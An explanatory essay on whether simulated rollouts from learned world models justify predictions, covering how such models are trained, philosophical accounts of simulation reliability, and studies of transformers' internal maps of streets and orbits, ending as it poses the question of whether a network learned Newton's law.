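# Whether simulated rollouts from learned world models justify predictions about outcomes

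## How a learned world model produces a predicted outcome

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned predictor that takes a situation and an action and returns either what comes next or a probability distribution over what could come next. Engineers build world models so that a robot, a game-playing program or a software agent can compare actions before taking any of them. They run the model forward, using each prediction as the input to the next. The resulting simulated future is called a rollout. How a rollout was produced strongly affects whether it gives good reason to expect the real future to resemble it.

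*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that makes such models, traces the phrase "world model" to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. A 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the term, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with two of the company's researchers. The term has since broadened, and World Labs complains that it now covers both a video generator whose flames look beautiful but break the laws of physics and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully.

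Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, define world models more narrowly. A system must predict how the outside world changes and, in robotics, what happens if the robot pushes, grasps or places something. Systems that only score situations as good or bad, or only pick actions, do not qualify. The requirement about actions matters most for planning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a model that learns from video alone, with no record of who did what, averages over whatever behaviour the footage contains. Its predictions are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a planner's own actions.

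### From records to one prediction

An agent interacts with its surroundings in a loop. It acts, its action changes the state of the world (everything that is the case at that moment), and it receives an observation. The observation is only a partial view of the state, such as a camera frame, a sensor reading, or a line of text on a screen. A single frame is rarely enough to tell what is happening. For example, a rolling orange looks much like a resting one in a photograph. World models therefore often take in a history of observations and actions. Here, "situation" means whatever a particular model takes in.

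The training data are records with three parts: the situation, the action, and the observation that followed. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which usually go by the letter θ. For every record, the model gives some probability to the observation that in fact came next. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded continuations as probable as possible. In symbols close to Zhu's, it looks for the θ that maximises

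Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ; θ),

where hₜ is the history up to time t, aₜ is the action, oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and the sum runs over all the records. The logarithm is there to turn a product of many small probabilities into a sum. A model that returns a single continuation instead of a distribution typically minimises the distance between its prediction and the recorded observation.

A small example shows what this comes to. A robot packs fruit and can grip each piece slowly or fast. The data hold 2,000 grips, 1,900 of them slow and 100 fast. Of the slow grips 1,710 succeeded, which is 90 percent, and of the fast grips 95 succeeded. The model receives the speed and the result of each grip and nothing else, not even the reason why anyone chose one speed over the other. Let p be the probability of success that the model gives to a fast grip. Over the fast records the sum is then

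95 log p + 5 log(1 − p),

and its slope, 95/p − 5/(1 − p), reaches zero at p = 0.95. The same calculation for slow grips gives 0.90. Fitting has reproduced the recorded frequencies. The planner, which is the part of an AI system that compares possible actions by their simulated outcomes and picks one, finds that 0.95 is larger than 0.90 and picks fast. Would 95 in 100 fast grips succeed if the robot gripped every fruit that way? The arithmetic leaves that open.

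A neural network that works from camera images does the same kind of fitting with millions of parameters, but it also returns a prediction for an image that resembles nothing in its training data. That prediction has the same format as one based on thousands of records and can look just as definite.

### From one prediction to a rollout

To simulate more than one step, the software starts from the present situation, picks an action, obtains the model's distribution over continuations, draws one of them at random, and treats it as if a sensor had recorded it. Then it does the same again:

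aₖ ~ π(· | ŝₖ),  ŝₖ₊₁ ~ p(· | ŝₖ, aₖ; θ),  for k = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

The hat marks a simulated situation (except in ŝ₀, the real starting point), and ~ means "drawn from". π is the policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, though a planner can also supply a fixed sequence of actions. H is the horizon, the number of steps or length of time the rollout covers. The model computes the first step from sensor measurements and every later step from its own output.

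A planner also needs a way to score rollouts. The reward is a number for a single step, high when the step goes as the designers want, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the rollout. Many systems discount rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Under the definition in the survey *World Models* (2026), the model predicts the reward along with the next situation. In other systems, a separate program or a person has to determine the reward from the simulated scene.

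Suppose the fruit robot fills a crate of ten, with a reward of 1 for each successful grip. One rollout of "always fast" might contain a failure at the seventh fruit and nine successes, for a return of 9. Because the draws are random, returns vary between rollouts, so the planner runs many and averages them. The average settles near 9.5 for fast and 9.0 for slow. The planner can also use the same rollouts to estimate the probability of filling a crate without a failure, although the model learned only from single grips. That probability is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, for fast grips and 0.90¹⁰, about 0.35, for slow ones.

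Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if one grip doesn't affect the next. That assumption is built into the model because its input doesn't include the gripper's condition. If a crushed plum leaves juice on the rubber, the rollout will miss any effect this has on the real odds for the next fruit.

Planners often carry out only the first action of the best simulated plan, then take in a new observation and plan again. Zhu describes this long-standing method, called model predictive control. The other common use of a world model is to generate a large amount of simulated experience and train a policy on it, so that the trained agent chooses actions without running any simulation.

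### Kinds of world model

Some models work on compressed states. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which turns each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code and the reward. It trains its policy on simulated rollouts of 16 steps. With a discount factor of 0.997 and rewards that arrive at a steady rate, about 95 percent of the return comes after those 16 steps, and a separate network, the critic, has to estimate that part. A predicted return from such a system is therefore partly simulation and partly the critic's estimate. People can inspect the simulated part because a decoder turns the codes back into images. Given five images and the list of actions, the model produced the next 45 frames of a maze.

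*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing system trained to predict only what its search uses: the reward, the value (the expected return from that point on) and the policy. In board games, it ran 800 simulations for each search. MuZero's internal state doesn't have to match the real board, so the model can be wrong about the position and still be useful for choosing a move.

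Some learned world models generate video of what will happen next. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, explain that conventional physics simulators rely on simplifications and struggle with soft, deformable objects, whereas a video model can learn how such objects behave from footage. They also warn that objects in the generated video sometimes appear, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways. Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to take the views from a robot's four cameras and a sequence of robot poses, and to generate what the cameras would show next. People then watched the eight-second rollouts and marked each as a success or a failure, so the predicted outcome depended on human judgement as well as on the model.

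Language models can play the same role for software agents, which act by calling tools, such as a shell command, a search or a click. A call may be hard to undo, so it helps to predict its result first, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of software environment. Given the history and the next action, the model writes out the expected response. In one case, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts an out-of-memory error message. But deleting a file can change the system without printing anything informative, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes, so a perfectly accurate prediction of the printed response would leave out the consequence that matters.

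Weather models fit the definition only if the action is left out, since a forecaster does not influence the weather, but they are still the clearest example of iteration. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere and returns the state six hours later. Repeating this step 60 times produces a 15-day forecast. The model adds new random noise at every step, so no two runs agree. Alet, Price and colleagues tested sets of 56 runs, known as ensembles. If 14 of the 56 runs contain a storm over a given city, the ensemble puts the chance of that storm at 25 percent.

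### Four claims that a rollout may support

After a rollout of the fruit robot, someone might conclude that the next fast grip will succeed, that it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding, that fast gripping is better than slow gripping, or that fast gripping will jam the machine less than once in a thousand grips. Evidence that is good enough for one of these claims can be nearly useless for another.

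A world model can justify a definite prediction only if the environment is mostly deterministic and the model tracks it closely. A predicted 0.95 probability of success does not justify saying that success will happen. When the situation and the action determine the outcome, as when a program has too little memory for its data, one rollout can be enough to support the prediction, and it can be refuted by a single real trial.

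Testing a predicted probability takes many comparable cases. One failed grip is only weak evidence against a predicted 0.95 chance of success. A few hundred real fast grips would test it, provided they were the kind the prediction covers. Extra rollouts can't replace those trials. A million simulated fast grips would determine the model's own figure to three decimal places, but that figure would still be based on 100 real grips, which leave a standard error of about two percentage points even if nothing else is wrong.

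Comparing two plans can be easier than predicting how often either will succeed, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. If the model overstated the success rates of slow and fast grips by ten percentage points each, the better grip would still come out ahead. An error that affected only fast grips would not cancel out and would distort the comparison. Choromanski and colleagues found a pattern similar to the first case when they checked their simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. It accurately ranked eight robot policies by their success in familiar scenes, but the success rates it predicted were too low. A developer could have relied on those rollouts to choose a policy, but not to estimate its failure rate.

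Claiming that the probability of a harm is below a given level requires the most evidence. Suppose that none of the 100 fast grips jammed the gripper. If the true jam rate were 3 percent, 100 grips would still produce no jams about one time in twenty, so this record rules out only rates above roughly 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 fast grips without a jam, or a separate argument that limits how wrong the model can be about jams. Finding a harm takes much less evidence than bounding its probability. Choromanski and colleagues searched for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes, and in one rollout a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. They then reproduced the behaviour with real props. This shows that the harm can occur but not how often, because the researchers picked the scenes to provoke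 trouble. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a frequency either.

All four claims travel the same road from the records to somebody's decision, and each stretch of it adds an assumption:

1. Fit to data. The model reproduces what followed in the records, and someone infers that it has learned how the world behaves.
2. Iteration. The software applies the model to its own predictions, ten times for a crate of fruit and 60 times for a 15-day forecast, and someone infers that the last step is still worth believing.
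3. Action. The records describe what followed when somebody or something chose to grip fast. The prediction concerns what would follow if the robot did so now, for every fruit.
4. Selection by a planner. The planner does not pick a plan at random to simulate and report. It picks the one with the best simulated outcome.
5. Statement of uncertainty. The system attaches a probability, a range or a set of differing rollouts to its prediction, and this too comes from a model.
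6. Reading by an overseer. A person or an institution that must decide whether to allow or trust the plan looks at a number, a video or a line of text, and concludes something about fruit, storms or files.

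## What could make belief in a simulated outcome justified

Philosophers call a belief justified when the believer has good enough reasons for it, or arrived at it in a good enough way, whether or not it is true. Suppose a programming error made the fruit robot's world model return 0.95 for every action. Its figure for fast grips might still match what happens on the packing line, and a person who believed it would then hold a true belief for no good reason. Someone who trusts a well-tested thermometer on the day it first fails has a justified belief that is false. The natural way to justify belief in a calculation is to check it, but nobody can check the calculation behind a rollout.

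### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two obstacles in *Grounds for trust*. A person may have no access to the steps because the computer produces and discards them too quickly, or may have access but be unable to check so many.

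Checking the arithmetic behind simulated rollouts by hand is impractical. A modest neural network with ten million parameters performs about ten million multiplications to predict one step, so a thousand rollouts of ten steps each take about 100 billion. A person who checked one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than 3,000 years, and would learn only that the computer had multiplied correctly.

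That last point makes learned models harder to justify than ordinary simulations. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes Humphreys, who thought that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. This is plausible for a simulated pendulum, because somebody wrote down the equation of motion and a physicist can recognise it in the steps. A learned model's parameters come from fitting, and usually no single parameter stands for friction or weight. Someone reading the slowed-down computation would see every step without seeing why those steps should match what happens to fruit.

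Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on poor software engineering and recommends well-structured, modular programs. Durán and Formanek reply that good software engineering involves deliberately hiding details. Newman's remedy is even less useful for a neural network, because training determines most of what the network's parts do.

Under reliabilism, a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result without checking its steps. If checking were required, nobody would be justified in believing the result of any large simulation, including an ordinary weather forecast.

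### Reliability in place of inspection

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed it, compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a bad machine. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism applies this view to simulations: researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of that reliability has to come from outside the computation, and Durán and Formanek name four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

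Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation means checking that model against the world. A learned world model has no separate equations of fruit-gripping for the program to solve, so verification only confirms that the software runs the trained network as intended, and justification depends almost entirely on validation. In the engineering account that Durán and Formanek follow, validators measure how far predictions fall from real outcomes, use that to estimate accuracy under the conditions of intended use, and decide whether it is good enough there. The estimate is the hard part for the fruit robot, because only one recorded grip in twenty was fast and the plan is to make every grip fast.

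In robustness analysis, researchers build several models with different structures, check whether they all predict the same thing, and then look for the shared structure responsible. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two epidemic simulations, one following individual Italians and the other following flows of people between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They disagreed by 5 to 10 percent on how much of the population would fall ill, and the researchers could trace the gap to the second model's assumption that people mix evenly. This method is harder to apply to learned models. Five networks trained on the same 2,000 grips, differing only in their random starting parameters, are not structurally different models, and they may agree only because their shared data has a gap. Researchers would also have to interpret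 the networks to find the common structure that explains their agreement, and the networks are too opaque for that.

A history of successes and failures supports techniques as well as particular programs, because engineers keep the methods that worked and drop those that didn't. Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one field may fail in another. They rate expert knowledge as rather weak by itself, though climate scientists have to rely on it more because data for validation are scarce. An experienced fruit packer could tell at once that 95 percent is too high for ripe plums, but there may be no one with the experience to judge a rollout of an unfamiliar software system in the same way.

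Each source must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers needs a good random-number generator, so somebody has to test the generator, and the testing method needs support too. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. In practice people stop at methods that nobody currently has reason to doubt, which is how most enquiry proceeds. But there has been little time to discover problems with a newly trained model, so the absence of known reasons to doubt it is weaker support.

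The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports a sharper criticism of testing, by John Symons and Jack Horner. They argue that software errors aren't randomly distributed, so testing a sample of a program's possible paths reveals little about the rest, and that testing every path is hopeless when there are more than 100 million. The code that runs a neural network has fewer branches than that, but a similar worry applies to the inputs, because changing a few pixels of an image can completely change the network's answer. A good score on a sample of images is evidence of how well the network will do on other images drawn in the same way, but much weaker evidence for images that a designer, an opponent or a planner has searched out.

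### Rare but serious errors

Reliabilists judge a way of forming beliefs by how many true beliefs it produces relative to false ones. In a 2020 talk about neural networks, Humphreys objected that this ignores how bad the errors are. A face-recognition program might name the right suspect nearly every time and then once, disastrously, name an innocent person. That error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys held that it can be serious enough that we should no longer call the program reliable.

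Durán's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, carried over from Ariane 4, had failed when converting a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software had worked throughout the Ariane 4 programme and in testing for Ariane 5. The loss is negligible if it is counted as one failure among many successes, but nobody thinks it was negligible.

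Durán's defence of reliabilism distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If a second, independent run under similar conditions gives the same serious error, bad luck is no longer a credible explanation. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been a passing fault that leaves the program's reliability intact. Durán adds further requirements for systematic errors. A program is reliable only under stated conditions, so when travellers put on face masks, users of a face-recognition system should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone improves the system. Users should also give up a reason for trust once a better reason undermines it. If a relevant check was missing altogether, the wider community has to notice. For example, software that scored patients for drug misuse flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and doctors could have caught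 the mistake by checking her medical history.

The rerun test does little to justify trust in a learned world model. A trained model with fixed parameters returns the same distribution whenever it receives the same input, so if it wrongly gives a jam almost no probability when the plum is wet, it will do so on every run. Nearly all the serious errors of a learned model are systematic in Durán's sense. Suspending trust when circumstances change is sound advice for someone who can see the change, as with face masks, but it fails when the model's input omits the relevant fact, such as the juice on the gripper. The other conditions for trust mostly apply only after the damage is done. Nobody had the better test before the launch, for example, so by Durán's rule the engineers were entitled to their trust until the rocket broke up.

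Durán would accept much of this, because the defence is about when people may go on calling an algorithm reliable, not about preventing accidents. Durán also grants that the conditions probably won't cover every case. The defence does show that the believer is reasonable, but being reasonable isn't enough for an overseer.

Humphreys's objection also points to a flaw in measuring reliability by the share of true beliefs. Suppose that one fast grip in a thousand jams the machine, and that a model predicts "no jam" every time. Its predictions are true 99.9 percent of the time, although it can't tell which grips will jam. For the grips that do jam, its predictions are true 0 percent of the time. A reliabilist can accept both figures, but then has to say which one matters, and that depends on which cases are used to measure reliability.

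### Reliable over which cases?

Any single prediction belongs to many classes, and the success rate may differ in each. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose the robot is about to grip a plum quickly while its rubber is still wet from the last one, and somebody believes the grip will succeed. Suppose also that video of the 100 recorded fast grips shows ten were of plums, and the rubber was wet for one of those ten.

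| Class of cases | Successful grips | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded grips | 1,805 of 2,000 | 90% |
| Fast grips | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Fast grips of plums | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Fast grips of plums with wet rubber | 0 of 1 | 0% |

If a justified belief needs a process that is right at least nine times in ten, the belief is justified only in the first two rows, even though the grip is the same in every row.

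Choosing the narrowest class makes reliability the same as truth, because that class contains only the coming grip and its success rate will be either 100 percent or zero. James Beebe proposed using statistics to choose the class, by dividing cases according to the factors that affect the success rate. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) presents a proof that this proposal either fails to settle on a class or also makes reliability the same as truth.

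Narrow classes also have less data. The rate for fast grips in general has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while the rate for plums, based on ten grips, has a standard error of about 15. Choosing a narrower class therefore means giving up precision for relevance, and there is no formula for how much to give up.

In practice, the decision at hand can help determine which cases are relevant. If the robot will pack plums all day tomorrow, the relevant cases are fast grips of plums, and the evidence is thin and unfavourable. If it will pack the old mixture of fruit, the 95 percent figure is a better guide. Durán's *Beyond transparency* makes a related point about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors, so there was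 no single answer to whether it was reliable. Anyone who says a world model is reliable needs to specify for which cases, and whoever chooses the cases can make the same model look good or bad.

### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart (2012) argues in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* that a run of a simulation is an argument carried out by a computer. Its premises are the assumptions people put into it, namely the starting conditions and the rules for each step, and its conclusion is the output. On this view, belief in the output is justified only if the premises are true and support it.

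Beisbart's example is a piece of gum swinging on a thread from the ceiling. Two premises give its angle φ and angular velocity v at the start. Two more say how to get from one moment to the next, a short time Δt later:

φᵢ = φᵢ₋₁ + Δt · vᵢ₋₁
vᵢ = vᵢ₋₁ + Δt · f(φᵢ₋₁, vᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₋₁),

where f gives the angular acceleration due to gravity, friction and an outside push. The conclusion is a list of angles and velocities. Because computers round off numbers, Beisbart weakens the conclusion to say that the gum will have approximately these values.

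The fruit robot's rollouts fit the same pattern. The premises are that each fast grip has a 0.95 chance of success and that no grip affects the next. The conclusion is that the robot has a 0.60 chance of filling a crate of ten without a failure. If the true chance of success per grip is 0.93, which is within one standard error of the estimate, the chance of filling the crate drops to 0.48. The computation adds no evidence that could make the conclusion more reliable than the premises.

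For a large neural network, the premise about each step would have to be that, for any situation and action, the network returns the correct probabilities of what comes next. Nobody can judge this premise by reading it, the way a physicist can judge f. Only evidence about how well the network predicts can support it, so the argument view also ends up depending on reliability. The view is still useful because it shows exactly which claim the evidence has to support.

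*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes this view. It accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but holds that people use them and learn from them differently. It describes simulations as surrogate experiments, knowingly carried out on the wrong kind of system. Even if that is right, someone who experiments on a stand-in for the gripper still has to show that the gripper would behave the same way.

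### Can running the model teach anything new?

Running a model can yield new knowledge about the world without a new observation, even if the rollout only draws out what the model already contains. Beisbart argues that people don't automatically know everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know the 95 percent figure without knowing that the chance of a perfect crate is only 60 percent. If the premises are justified and the reasoning is sound, the new belief is also justified, and if it is true it can count as knowledge.

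It can't yield new evidence that the model is right. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* Beisbart and Norton (2012) discuss simulations that use random draws, as most rollouts do, and argue that the randomness opens no new channel of knowledge. The results still follow from the assumptions built in. Probability theory makes the point exact. Let A be the hypothesis that the model is accurate about the real gripper, and R a batch of rollouts. R depends on the parameters, the starting situation and the random draws, and on nothing that happens on the packing line. For someone who already knows what the model predicts, R is therefore equally probable either way:

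P(R | A) = P(R | not A), so by Bayes's rule P(A | R) = P(A).

A million rollouts leave the probability that the model is accurate where it was.

The condition about already knowing what the model predicts matters because someone who doesn't know can learn from a single rollout that the model is bad. If they see an orange sink through the floor of the crate, they can rightly conclude this from what they know about oranges. Rollouts that look sensible are weaker evidence that the model is good, since it can be wrong about success rates even when every scene it generates looks normal.

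The philosopher Wendy Parker, drawing on Deborah Mayo's work on experiments, asks for more severe tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. Rollouts of fast grips fail that test by themselves, because the model would return 0.95 whatever the real rate was. Twenty real grips are a better test, because their results could contradict the prediction.

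### Theory, tested techniques and purpose

According to Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of science, scientific simulations usually start from an accepted theory, such as the physics of fluids, but also rely on approximations and programming tricks that no theory dictates. Modellers often have too little data to check the results directly. They trust the tricks because the tricks have worked for many modellers over many years. One of them, artificial viscosity, treats a fluid as thicker than it is, but this inaccuracy helps the simulation as a whole come out right.

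A learned world model can borrow tested techniques, since engineers know a good deal about which network designs and training methods tend to work. What it usually lacks is the theory. To see what that costs, take a pendulum with a thread one metre long. For small swings without friction or pushing, theory gives the time of one full swing as

T = 2π√(l/g),

where l is the length and g the strength of gravity. Lengthen the thread to four metres and T doubles. A physicist can believe this without having timed a four-metre pendulum, because the theory behind the formula has passed tests on clocks, falling bodies and planets. A network trained on pendulums between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long may match the formula perfectly over that range. Its training data give no comparable reason to trust its answer for four metres, since endlessly many curves agree near one metre and part company further out.

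Theory also helps identify which past cases are relevant to a prediction. A physicist knows that moisture changes friction and that the plum's colour doesn't, so she can tell which past grips resemble the next one in the ways that matter. Without theory, somebody has to learn from the data which similarities matter, and the data may not include the cases needed to learn this.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán goes further and argues that high accuracy without a connection to scientific knowledge doesn't justify belief at all. The main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminal or non-criminal by their faces. It was about 95 percent accurate. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as a sign that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán answers that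 criminality depends on laws and social conditions, none of which the program included, and that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing anyone a criminal on this basis.

Durán is surely right about the faces, but the general lesson seems too strong. A lack of theory doesn't rule out justification, though it limits it more tightly to the conditions that people have tested. Durán also cites Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets well while misdescribing how they move. Sailors and astronomers could reasonably trust it on positions but not on the distances between planets, because its success with positions was little evidence about distances. Similarly, a high score on one collection of photographs supports belief about photographs gathered in the same way, but without a theory we lack the main reason to expect the pattern to hold elsewhere. People can also reasonably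 trust a learned weather model because of its record of forecasts, even if nobody has written the laws of fluid flow into it.

The difference between learned world models and ordinary simulations is also one of degree. Modellers often choose equations because a computer can solve them, and sometimes adjust them so that errors in one place cancel errors in another. Winsberg concludes that checking the equations can't be fully separated from checking the computation. Training a network extends this kind of adjustment to millions of parameters, which are changed together until the final prediction fits.

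Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view is that one should evaluate a model for a particular use rather than in general. Detailed numerical predictions call for stricter standards than claims about broad patterns of behaviour. The fruit robot's model might be adequate for choosing between two speeds, inadequate for promising a customer how many crates will be perfect, and useless for predicting jams. MuZero's model is adequate for choosing moves but would be a poor source of beliefs about where the pieces will stand. The purpose gives the reference class a principled basis because it determines which predictions have to be right, how accurate they must be, and under what conditions.

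### Imagination held to the facts

People also simulate outcomes by imagining them. A traveller wondering whether a suitcase will fit in an overhead locker may reach a justified belief by picturing lifting it in and turning it sideways, before touching it. Amy Kind argues that imagining can justify belief when the imaginer keeps to how things are, changes only what the question requires, and works out the consequences of that change. This responds to a long-standing doubt among philosophers that imagination could justify beliefs, since people can imagine anything. Timothy Williamson adds that much of this imagining is involuntary. A person deciding whether to jump a stream chooses to imagine the jump, but their experience of jumping determines how far the imagined jump carries them.

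This account is perhaps the closest match to how a world model works. The planner supplies the present situation and an action, and parameters shaped by past experience determine what follows. The account also explains why a free-running video generator and a careful rollout can look alike but deserve different treatment, since the generator's flames only have to look right.

Joshua Myers argues that an imagining can be justified or unjustified, depending on the evidence it is based on, and that it passes this status on to the resulting belief. For a rollout to be justified in this way, records of relevantly similar situations and actions must constrain each predicted step. Training imposes such constraints where records are plentiful. Elsewhere the network still produces a prediction, but one that depends more on how the network happens to fill gaps than on anything that occurred. Looking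 at a rollout doesn't reveal which steps the records constrain. The person imagining the jump is a little better off, since trying to picture something quite unfamiliar often feels like guessing.

### The planner and the overseer

A planner acts on predictions, whether or not it has beliefs in any full sense, so we can ask whether its reliance on them is justified. According to simple reliabilism, this depends only on whether the world model is in fact reliable for the choices in question, even if nobody has ever tested it.

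An overseer needs more than a reliable model, because without testing the overseer can't tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement to simple reliabilism, that anyone who believes a checking procedure is reliable must be able to give reasons for that belief. Beisbart (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from the argument view, that knowledge from a simulation requires good premises, a valid inference, and reasons to believe that the computer carried out the right inference.

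Some philosophers, following Tyler Burge, hold that people are entitled to trust a stranger's directions or their own eyes until they have a reason for doubt. Some have extended this idea to simulations, which would let an overseer accept a simulated outcome by default. Symons and Ramón Alvarado object, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, that a machine isn't trustworthy just because its makers or the mathematics inside it are. Similarly, the soundness of arithmetic isn't enough reason to trust a person's sums; the person must also have shown some skill at it. Their objection is especially strong for a new world model, which has no record of its own and may differ from its predecessor in ways that its makers can't list.

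An overseer may also have evidence that the planner lacks. Suppose the overseer sees that today's crates hold only ripe plums. The fruit robot's model receives only the grip speed, so the planner will still output 0.95. The overseer would be wrong to believe that figure, even if the planner's method is perfectly reliable over the mixed fruit in the records.

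## Whether a good fit to data means the model has the right dynamics

Developers usually test a world model on held-out data, records from the same collection that they did not use for training. A low error on these records shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples, but it mainly supports predictions about records gathered in the same way. A planner may use the model to predict the results of actions that people rarely took, in situations that arise only because of its own plan. The accuracy of those predictions depends on whether the model has the right dynamics, the rules by which a situation and an action lead to the next situation.

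### Two models that agree on every record

Suppose the belt that brings fruit to the robot has a motor with numbered settings, and that the records cover only settings 1, 2 and 3. The belt advanced 10 cm at setting 1, 20 cm at setting 2 and 30 cm at setting 3. One model computes the distance as d = 10u, where u is the setting. Another computes

d = 10u − 5(u − 1)(u − 2)(u − 3).

The extra term is zero at all three recorded settings, so the two models agree on every record, including the held-out ones. At setting 4, d = 10u gives 40 cm and the longer formula gives 10 cm, a result that might occur if the motor overloaded and the belt slipped. A million more records at settings 1 to 3 wouldn't help us choose between the models, because both predict them equally well. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data.

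Most people would guess d = 10u because it is simpler. That is often reasonable, but motors do overload, and the preference for simplicity doesn't come from the records. A neural network's inductive bias plays a similar role. It is the tendency of a given design and training method to fill gaps in the data one way rather than another, and a held-out test from settings 1 to 3 doesn't measure it.

Single-step tests can also miss errors in situations that the data do cover. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only rule is that players can't use a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, so it would score almost perfectly on next-move prediction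 without having any model of the game.

### Street maps and detours

Vafa and colleagues looked for the same problem in networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. They then trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The networks did not receive the map. One learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks.

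On the usual tests, nearly all of the networks' top predictions were legal turns, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, and on a test of this, where the real map scores 1, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors couldn't account for this, because routes from the real map with errors added at the same rate produced a far more accurate drawing.

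The two networks handled detours very differently, which their scores on predicting the next turn did not reveal. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 percent. With 10 percent replaced, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. It had learned from routes full of wrong turns and what followed them, which shortest routes do not contain.

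Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) revise part of this story in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map in the internal activity of the random-walk network. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90 percent of the time. They also showed that the network uses the map. When they edited the activity as if the taxi stood at a different intersection, the next turn suited the new location in 93 percent of their test scenes, compared with 8 percent when they inserted a random intersection.

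According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appear when the network's internal signal for its current position weakens and it applies the streets of one intersection to another. This happens mostly late in long rides that are still far from their destination. Such moments made up 0.1 percent of the situations in training but 5.4 percent of those in the test used to draw the map. Artificially strengthening the signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

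The revision applies only to the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, the researchers could locate the taxi that reliably at only 13 and 17 percent of intersections. The revision also gives limited assurance to someone relying on the random-walk network for a route, because that network completed only 63 percent of rides when Beckmann and colleagues forced it into detours. A developer who finds an accurate map inside a network still can't tell from it when the network will get the taxi's position wrong.

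### Orbits with and without gravity

Physics offers a sharper test, because the correct dynamics are known exactly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, which means that they accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the true positions. The simulator had used Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its star is

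F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Had the network learned this?

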